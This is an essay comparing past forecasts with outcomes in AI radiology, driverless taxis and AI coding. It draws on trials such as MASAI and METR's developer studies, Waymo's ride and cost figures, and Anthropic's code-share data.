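Radiologists' productivity had already risen sharply once, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, it rose within a year by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. The typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient sent home from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent, and doctors began to order whole-body CT scans that they had once reserved for exceptional injuries.

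Economists call demand elastic when it responds strongly to price, and demand for scans also responds to waiting times. If AI cuts the time radiologists take to read each scan by a fifth, the number of scans has to rise by a quarter to keep their total reading hours the same. The caseload did rise by a quarter between 2018 and early 2025, but AI can't explain much of that increase, because few radiologists were using it for most of that period. The population is ageing, and people over 65 have at least twice as many scans as younger people. More Americans have health insurance than before the Affordable Care Act. Doctors in busy emergency departments also order scans to save time or to protect themselves from lawsuits.

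Growing demand explains well why radiologists are busy, but it is weaker evidence that AI made them busy. Growth in scans also depends on having enough technologists to take them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, counts about 2,920 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, roughly 600 fewer than one would expect for a labour market of its size. Where a shortage of technologists limits the number of scans, reading scans faster will not produce many more of them, and could eventually reduce the need for radiologists.

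### Screening with one radiologist or none

Breast screening is where AI has come closest to replacing radiologists' work. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, though about 97 per cent are normal. These programmes can therefore give AI the second reader's work and still have a doctor look at every image.

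The best evidence comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest, with the AI's marks to help. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported 44 per cent fewer readings and 29 per cent more cancers found in the AI group, with a similar rate of false alarms. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings, with 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial covered only one AI system in one country, but it tested that system in live screening, where the older software had failed.

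AI can save at most half of the readings in a double-reading programme if one person still reads every image. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that ran AI on 30,724 past examinations and calculated what would have happened if radiologists had read only those the AI scored as high-risk. Human reading would have fallen by about 70 per cent, and the programme would have missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many extra cancers radiologists would find with the time saved, which a study of past examinations cannot measure.

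In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) calls the certification the first of its kind. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining examinations, and the certification doesn't cover women who have symptoms. Vara's best-known study tested a different way of using the software, so the evidence for the certified use is less impressive than the certification itself. In the United States, some new practices have built their work around AI from the start and claim to make radiologists more efficient, according to WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026).

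Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Hospital leaders who share this view point to lower costs and AI's results in screening mammography, and say regulation is the obstacle. Rishi Seth, a radiologist at Rad AI, replies in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that most tools detect a single finding, while a complex scan requires a judgement about many organs and the patient's history. He also argues that removing the radiologist leaves it unclear whether the hospital or the vendor is responsible for a mistake, and that the savings would be small because radiologists' salaries are less than 1 per cent of hospitals' operating costs.

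Both men have an interest in the answer, since Katz has to pay radiologists and Seth's company sells them software. Katz has a good case for screening mammograms, at least where there is a second reader to replace. Seth is more convincing about radiology as a whole, but even he thinks it highly likely that autonomous reading will eventually become viable.

### Did the forecast deter trainees?

Hinton's forecast may have helped cause the shortage of radiologists that now makes it look so wrong. A radiology trainee wrote in The New Republic that "at least a few people" they knew had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that fear of AI may still be putting students off. In a survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said they had ruled it out because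 of anxiety about AI.

That is reasonable evidence that the forecast changed some people's plans, though students who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. It is poor evidence that the forecast reduced the number of radiologists. The number who train depends on how many residency places hospitals offer, as long as they can fill them, and Reincke describes radiology as one of the most competitive programmes. If one student chooses surgery and another takes the place, the number of radiologists stays the same.

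Even a moderate effect would explain little of the shortage. If the forecast had left 5 per cent of about 1,100 training places empty each year for three years, the country would now have about 165 fewer radiologists, or about 2 per cent of the vacancies advertised in May 2026. For the effect to be larger, hospitals would have to have cut places, or decided not to add them, because they believed Hinton. They offered a record number of places in 2025, which suggests that they did not do this for long, if at all.

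## Driverless taxis

Hinton's forecast was a remark at a conference. Companies forecast driverless taxis in press releases and investor presentations, and spent billions of dollars trying to meet the dates, but missed nearly all of them. Yet by late 2026, people in about 15 American cities could hail a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, while New York and Boston still had none.

### Forecasts from 2012 to 2019

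The table compares six forecasts with what happened. John Zimmer was president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, and RethinkX is a think tank that studies technological disruption.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2012: Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said one could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could try driverless cars | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 |
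| August 2016: Ford planned a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car for ride-hailing in 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing the system, closed in October 2022 without a driverless public service |
| September 2016: Zimmer expected autonomous cars to provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | In 2021 people still drove nearly all Lyft rides |
| May 2017: RethinkX expected fleets of autonomous electric cars to provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030 | In 2026 Waymo's share of the miles Americans drive was well under 0.1% |
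| March 2018: Waymo and Jaguar planned "up to 20,000" cars in the first two years of production, from 2020 | Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| April 2019: Elon Musk said Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the next year | Tesla started a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin's forecast was the closest. He expected the public to get its first rides within five years, and it took eight. Forecasts about numbers were much less accurate. Tesla did not launch the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, until September 2026, and then only in six cities (Khalifeh, 2026, *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*).

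Some people in the field made better forecasts. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's car project, told a Texas audience that driverless cars might be three years away or thirty, and that both were partly true because the cars would start where the roads were easy and the weather was good, and reach other places much later. His time range was too wide to test, but he was right about how the cars would spread.

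In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made the more specific prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks was too pessimistic by more than seven years, unless cars that sometimes get help from remote staff don't count as driverless.

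### Why the early dates slipped

Waymo started a paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, with an employee behind the wheel on most trips. In October 2020 it removed these employees and opened the service to the public, in an area of about 50 square miles with wide streets and sunny weather.

Legal restrictions explain little of the delay up to then. Arizona had welcomed driverless cars for years, and in 2017 Texas passed a law that allowed them and stopped cities from making their own rules. Yet nobody had a large service in Phoenix or Dallas by 2020, so the causes must have been mainly technical or commercial.

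Rare situations were one difficulty. Engineers can demonstrate a car on ordinary roads long before it can handle a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a fire hose lying across the street. A safety driver can easily handle these situations, but a taxi company doesn't save on wages if each car still needs a driver.

Proving that the cars were safe was another. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is:

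e^(-rn)

For this to fall to 5 per cent, rn has to be about 3, which makes n about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, assuming no deaths at all. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it could cover 275 million miles there in about two years. Regulators did not wait for this proof. They also looked at minor crashes, which are much more common and so provide enough data sooner.

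### Cruise

General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016 and told investors the next year that it would launch a large driverless service in dense cities in 2019. Cruise first carried the public without a driver in San Francisco in early 2022. In August 2023 California's regulator let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour. City officials objected, and the fire department had already logged 55 reports of driverless cars getting in its way that year.

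On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them the footage of the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned within a month.

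General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise had lost its permits and a year of progress because of the accident and its response to it, but it had also been expensive to run. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for every car. Waymo kept its permits on the same streets, so this was more a failure of one company than a general loss of permission to run driverless taxis.

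### Waymo's growth

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. By June 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 a week in ten cities, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count from September of at least 3,800 cars in 14 cities, or 15 if San José is counted separately. More than half of the cars were in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

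Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month is probably too high. Herger assumes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the regulator's figures in Hubbard's article show a record 1.53 million for all of California in September. If cars elsewhere were as busy as California's, the national total was about 2.7 million a month, or 640,000 a week.

That is still remarkable growth, though it has slowed in California. Rides there in September were 50 per cent higher than a year earlier, but only about 8 per cent above the weekly peak in April. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, and rides fell over the summer. The company is also expanding its territory quickly, and added nearly 250 square miles across five markets in one week of October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

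### New York: a market closed by law

Waymo would need three things to carry a paying passenger through New York City without a driver. The legislature would have to change a state law that requires a human driver with a hand on the wheel. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission would have to change its rules, which do not allow autonomous vehicles to work as taxis. Waymo would also need permission to test. In 2025 the city gave it a six-month permit to test with a driver behind the wheel, but the permit expired in March 2026. Khalifeh reports that Waymo has since gathered data there with people driving its cars.

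In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies run driverless pilots elsewhere in the state. She withdrew the plan a month later, after lawmakers and labour groups objected. A spokesperson said that "the support was not there to advance this proposal", according to Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal* (2026). Because the plan was part of the annual budget, a defeat like this delays it by about a year unless someone introduces a separate bill.

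The commission is worried about the livelihoods of the city's 180,000 drivers. Many drivers remember Uber's arrival, which devastated the yellow cab business. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, thinks driverless cars could eliminate the job.

Better safety evidence has not ended opposition to driverless taxis, and a forecaster who assumed it would fade as crash rates fell would have been too optimistic. In July 2026 a team at Hunter College led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. The team retracted the report after Waymo pointed out errors, and the corrected version found 62 per cent fewer injury crashes for Waymo, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). Waymo does not run a service in New York, so the comparison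 reflects differences between cities as well as between drivers. Schwartz now expects the cars to prove safer than people, but still worries about what will happen when ten companies compete for the same streets.

Popa writes that Waymo is absent from New York for political reasons, not technical ones. The law is certainly enough to keep Waymo out, but technical problems might still hold it back if the law changed. Waymo has had only a few months of supervised testing in New York, so nobody knows how soon it could run a reliable service there in snow and among double-parked lorries.

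### Boston and the other cities

Boston has a similar dispute. A proposed city ordinance would forbid driverless cars until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and would require a human operator in each car even after that. An advisory committee would include four labour organisations, according to Reason (2025). In spring 2026, Governor Maura Healey's office dropped a state provision to legalise driverless ride-hailing after meeting labour leaders. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, attributes the decision to a new union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers.

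A Boston official also told a hearing in 2025 that Waymo had not shown it could operate in a place like Boston. That was a fair technical objection, but a ban on driverless service makes it hard for Waymo to answer. Boston is a large market. A 2024 state report counted 91 million ride-hailing trips in Massachusetts, more than 40 per cent of which began in Boston, according to WGBH (2025). The Boston trips come to about 700,000 a week, slightly more than the estimate above for Waymo's rides nationwide.

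Bills to expand driverless services stalled in at least eight states in early 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reports. But opponents lost in Minneapolis, where the mayor vetoed a rule the council had passed requiring a human monitor in every driverless taxi. An attempt to override the veto failed on a 7–5 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

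The 14 cities on Herger's list are in seven states, none of them in the Northeast. In several of these states, cities have little or no power to refuse driverless taxis. For the next few years, a state's law is probably a better guide to where the taxis will appear than the size of its cities.

### The cost of empty miles

A taxi earns money only with a passenger aboard. Hubbard reports that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. If e is the empty share, the cost per passenger mile is:

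cost per mile driven / (1 - e)

The table uses an invented cost of $1.50 for each mile driven.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Miles driven per passenger mile | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Cost per passenger mile | $2.55 | $2.88 |
| Cost of a four-mile trip | $10.19 | $11.52 |

A passenger mile costs almost twice as much as a mile driven, and the increase in empty driving alone raised the cost of a passenger mile by 13 per cent in one quarter. These figures slightly overstate the problem, because the company pays for the car and its parking space whether or not the car moves.

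The regulator's data do not explain the increase. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than riders, or sent cars to prepare new areas. In the second case, the empty miles are a complementary investment and should pay off later. But if Waymo had too many cars, the planned expansion could lead to even more empty miles.

People who drive for Uber and Lyft also cover many empty miles. A 2019 study that the two companies commissioned found that drivers had passengers for 54 to 62 per cent of their miles in six American regions. But those drivers usually own their cars and bear much of the cost of the empty miles. Waymo doesn't have to pay a driver, but it bears that cost itself.

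Waymo also has to pay for depots where staff charge and clean the cars, and for workers who help the cars remotely. In the third quarter, its California cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times, or once every 206 miles. If each stop took three minutes of a worker's time, the total would be about 90 hours a day for a fleet of over 2,000 cars. That much labor is cheap on a normal day, but many requests can arrive at once. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, cars stalled at dark traffic lights as requests for confirmation piled up.

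A rule requiring a person in each car would cost far more. Each car in California's fleet gives about 24 rides a day. Paying an attendant $20 an hour for 16 hours would add $320 a day, or $13 a ride, which is more than the whole cost of the four-mile trip in the table. *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Waymo called the proposal "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles", which is about right on these figures.

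### How much a missed date should count

When Ford gave up on Argo AI in October 2022, Ford's chief executive wrote that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off". Within two years Waymo was giving 100,000 paid rides a week. Ford may still have been right about profit, but missed deadlines did not prove that the technology had failed.

A rough calculation shows how little the missed dates should have changed a forecaster's mind. Suppose that in 2016 she thought it equally likely that driverless taxis would work within 15 years or that the approach was a dead end. Companies tend to announce optimistic dates, so even if the technology was going to work, she would expect them to miss a 2021 deadline 80 per cent of the time. If it was a dead end, they would certainly miss it. After the miss, the probability that it would work is:

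(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

Her estimate should have fallen only from 50 to 44 per cent. Several companies missed their dates, but this should not have lowered it much further, because they had all made the same mistake about the same problem. Two years of public rides in Phoenix were much better evidence, and they supported a higher estimate.

A missed date is still not a good sign. Driverless taxis are memorable because they eventually grew, but other late technologies never arrived. A missed date can also matter a great deal to one company, as it did to Argo AI, even when a competitor succeeds.

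Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The first target meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The second is the same number Waymo and Jaguar gave in 2018, but Waymo now has a working service and billions of dollars in new funding. Waymo will probably keep growing, but its record is a good reason to add a year or two to the 2027 date.

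## Software development

AI has become a regular part of the work faster in software development than in any other trade. A programmer needs at most an employer's consent to use an AI model to write code, while Waymo can't carry passengers through New York City without a driver until the state changes its law. Even so, people who knew the technology well misjudged how quickly programmers would adopt it, some expecting too much and others too little.

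### Amodei's forecast

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He said programmers would still have to decide what an application should do, settle its design and judge whether it was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

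Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) restated the forecast as 90 per cent of "all the code produced", which is a natural reading but very hard to check.

The best figures come from Amodei's own company, Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that can edit files, run programs and work through a task in many steps. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), the filing put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 per cent. September 2026 was a year after the later of the two dates Amodei had forecast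 for 90 per cent.

Figures for the rest of the industry are much rougher. In February 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Code made about 4 per cent of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, where most of the world's programmers keep their code. The figure leaves out all other coding agents, so it doesn't show the total share made by AI.

The growth in commits suggests that agents' share was much higher by mid-2026. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025, or 19 million a week, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. If people were still making 19 million a week by hand and agents made the rest, agents accounted for 93 per cent. That estimate is probably too high, and it gives a commit to an abandoned hobby project the same weight as one to a bank's payment system. Amodei's forecast seems to have been about a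 year early for the companies that use agents most, but no available count is good enough to score it for everyone else.

In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take a year or two. An error of that size is small in a ten-year forecast of capability but very large in a six-month forecast of use.

### What counts as AI-written code

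The published shares measure several different things.

| Measure | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Lines merged into Anthropic's production code, May 2026 | over 80% |
| All Anthropic's code, including scripts and experiments, by its leaders' estimate | 90% or more |
| "Contributions" to Anthropic's code, September 2026 | over 90% |
| Commits on GitHub made by Claude Code, early 2026 | about 4% |
| Tasks in developing Anthropic's models that Claude did by itself, reported in September 2026 | 26% |

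The first two figures differ partly because experimental scripts are easy to hand to an agent and often do not reach the product. Code that other software generated automatically also counts as not Claude's in the production figure, which lowers Claude's share even though no person wrote that code. As Montoro notes, the filing does not define "contribution", which could mean a line or a whole set of changes.

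The last row, from ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026), gives a share of work rather than of code. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) adds that Claude takes part in over 90 per cent of Anthropic's research and development. So a company can have AI write nearly all its code while people still direct most of the work.

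AI's share of code can rise while people write as much as before. If an engineer types 100 lines a day and an agent starts adding 900, AI's share becomes 90 per cent. This matters at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing reports more than 45 times for the third quarter. Engineers' useful output is unlikely to have grown more than fivefold in three months, so either the two documents use different counting methods or lines of code have become a very poor measure of work.

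### METR's trial in 2025

Early experiments on AI and programming were encouraging. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as they could, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were 56 per cent faster (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*). But a simple web server is a textbook exercise, and the model's training data probably included many of them.

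For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add. The 246 tasks took about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. When developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

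Before the coin toss, the developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result, and paid them more for more accurate forecasts. The table shows what these forecasts imply for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Minutes for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | -39% | 37 |
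| Machine-learning experts' forecast | -38% | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | -24% | 46 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | -20% | 48 |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 |

The developers were slower with AI, but after months of using it they still believed it had made them faster. They were otherwise decent judges of their own work, since their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

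Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the model's suggestions and often had to make major changes to the code they kept. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Many conventions in an old project are not written down, so the model lacked information that the developers had.

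The trial was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. They thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects. Similarly, cotton mills gained more easily from electricity when they were built for it.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without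 AI.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

A trial could understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on six of them and 60 per cent on the other four. The average saving across all ten is 30 per cent, but the trial will measure only 10 per cent if the developer holds back those four.

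Recording the time spent on each task had also become difficult because developers would work on other things while an agent ran. METR concluded that its experimental design was no longer reliable and began considering alternatives, such as shorter experiments with higher pay or fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

The developers' reluctance to give up AI is some evidence that it helped them, but doesn't prove that it made them faster. Several in the first trial had found working with AI less tiring, and many kept using Cursor afterwards despite the measured slowdown.

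### Current tools

AI models have become much more capable since the first trial. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a model released a year later could do tasks that take 12 hours. The 19 per cent slowdown was measured with tools that few professionals still use, and it was too pessimistic as a forecast for 2026.

Most of the newer estimates are self-reported. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for extra tasks that would take hours by hand but aren't worth much, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have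 read in a table. On one version of the value question, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

There are good reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. In the two cases where METR could look at the public results, it found the claim exaggerated.

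Logs of agents' work make it possible to estimate time savings without relying on people's memory. METR (2026) had a model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits because they cover only work that people chose to give to an agent.

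How much programmers use AI tools is easier to observe. Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, compared with two hours for the handlers at the hypothetical insurer. The share of GitHub projects with some agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Given all this evidence, current tools very likely speed up most programmers, but the size of the gain is still uncertain.

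### From faster coding to faster delivery

Writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share s of it faster by a factor of a. That share now takes s/a and the rest still takes 1 - s, so the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 - s) + s/a)

Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, argues that requirements, review and testing still hold most teams back. An earlier version of the essay put writing code at 25 to 35 per cent of the development cycle. If coding takes 30 per cent of the time, doing it ten times as fast speeds up the whole job by only about 1.37 times. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

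| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

In the first row, going from ten times as fast to instant adds almost nothing. A team would gain more by extending AI to testing and review, as in the lower rows.

Review can become the bottleneck even if each review takes no longer than before. Suppose a team's programmers write 15 changes a day and its reviewers can check 20. If agents raise the number written to 60, the team can deliver 20 changes a day, a third more than before, and the backlog grows by 40 a day. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code. Its staff also have far more ideas for projects than the company can pursue, so choosing among them takes more time.

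Skipping code review would clear the queue of changes waiting for it but let more mistakes through. DORA, a long-running research programme on how teams deliver software, has linked AI adoption to both faster delivery and less stable systems, according to Dubach.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which can make it too pessimistic. Kwa (2026) considers a researcher who can use more code in place of other work, for example by running ten cheap experiments instead of spending a week choosing the best one. In the simplest version of the model, useful output grows by:

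M^β

Here M is the factor by which the amount of code grew, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. With M at 8, as at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, and β at 0.5, output grows 2.8-fold. Amdahl's law would allow at most a twofold increase. Kwa points out that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could not have more than doubled either, because the other work would have limited it.

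This assumes that the new lines are as useful as the old ones. In METR's first trial, developers produced between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks done with AI. Kwa corrects for wordiness and for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. The median estimate in a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers was 4, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. A gain of about 2 times seems the safest estimate, since people also write code they hardly need when writing it takes so little effort. The formula would give 6.7 for the filing's 45, which is hard to believe.

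### How teams have rearranged the work

Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct agents and review the results. One employee said in the spring of 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. To reduce the engineers' reviewing work, another copy of Claude checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, leaving the rest for people or tests to catch.

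The tools are also doing more of the job. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people increasingly used the agent to run software, analyse data and write documents. In terms of Amdahl's law, s is rising along with a.

One Anthropic employee missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of one another, such as help getting a script to run. Asking Claude is faster and leaves no one owing a favour, but it means colleagues ask each other for help less often. Junior programmers may lose the most from this, since such favours are also a way to learn.

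### Why software moved first

Frey and Osborne gave developers of application software only a 4 per cent chance of being automatable, another sign that they misjudged which work AI would reach first. Software moved ahead partly because a computer can check a lot of code by running it. A programmer can learn from a failed test within seconds that something is wrong, whereas a radiologist may not learn for months that a scan was misread. Checkable answers also help companies train the models. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, where software can verify an answer automatically, but cautioned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

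The work is also digital from start to finish. An agent can read the files, make a change and test it without a camera, a vehicle or a person to carry out its instructions. The team can usually restore the earlier version if a change is bad, so trying one carries little risk.

Most programmers don't need a licence, and no public insurer refuses to pay for code because a machine wrote it, so a company can start using an agent as soon as it trusts the results. Adoption will probably be slower for aircraft and medical device software, which regulators have to approve.

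Programmers can also adapt AI tools to their own work. If an agent keeps breaking a project's conventions, a programmer can write down the conventions for the agent or add a test that rejects the mistake. An insurance claims handler would have to ask the IT department or the vendor to change the tool. Some people expect agents to make these changes for workers in other trades, but programmers could already make them without that help.

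Software teams had another advantage over AT&T, which had to invent new ways to do the operators' other tasks. Many teams already tested and reviewed every change before merging it, because people make mistakes too. They could put an agent's work through the same process, though it wasn't designed for so many changes.

These advantages mostly occur together in software development, so software alone can't show which matters most. Accounting has only some of them. It is digital and fairly easy to check, but auditors need licences. If accountants adopt agents quickly for bookkeeping but slowly for audits, that would suggest licences matter a good deal.

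### Programmers' jobs

The clearest sign of trouble is among young programmers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment held up much better among older ones.

AI is unlikely to explain the early part of that decline. Claude was writing only a few per cent of the code at Anthropic at the start of 2025, and few employers were probably further ahead. Interest rates had risen sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Some employers may have stopped hiring juniors before AI could do their work, because they expected it to improve. The figures end before most of the growth in agents, so they are weak evidence about the effects of the tools of 2026.

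As with medical scans, the total number of jobs also depends on demand. If a team of 100 becomes 1.37 times as productive, 73 people can do the same work. All 100 keep their jobs if demand rises by 37 per cent. If productivity doubles, demand has to double too. The surge in commits shows that people produce far more code when writing it takes less work, but it doesn't show that anyone will pay programmers to maintain that code.

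Amodei expected AI to make programmers more productive while they still had to do some small part of the job, and then to take over that part too. The evidence so far fits the first part of this forecast. He gave no date for the second, which was probably wise given how his forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code turned out.

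## Generative AI across the workforce since 2022

Programmers who use Claude Code spend about half of a normal working week with it. American workers as a whole spend about 5 per cent of their hours with generative AI, or two hours of a 40-hour week, according to the August 2026 figures in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. That average includes the majority who don't use it at work. Sources disagree much more about firms, with credible estimates of the share using AI in 2026 ranging from a quarter to nearly nine tenths.

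### What the Census Bureau asks

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, considers the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI. The survey has a sample of 1.2 million businesses. Every two weeks the Bureau sends questions to a sixth of them, and about 20,000 reply.

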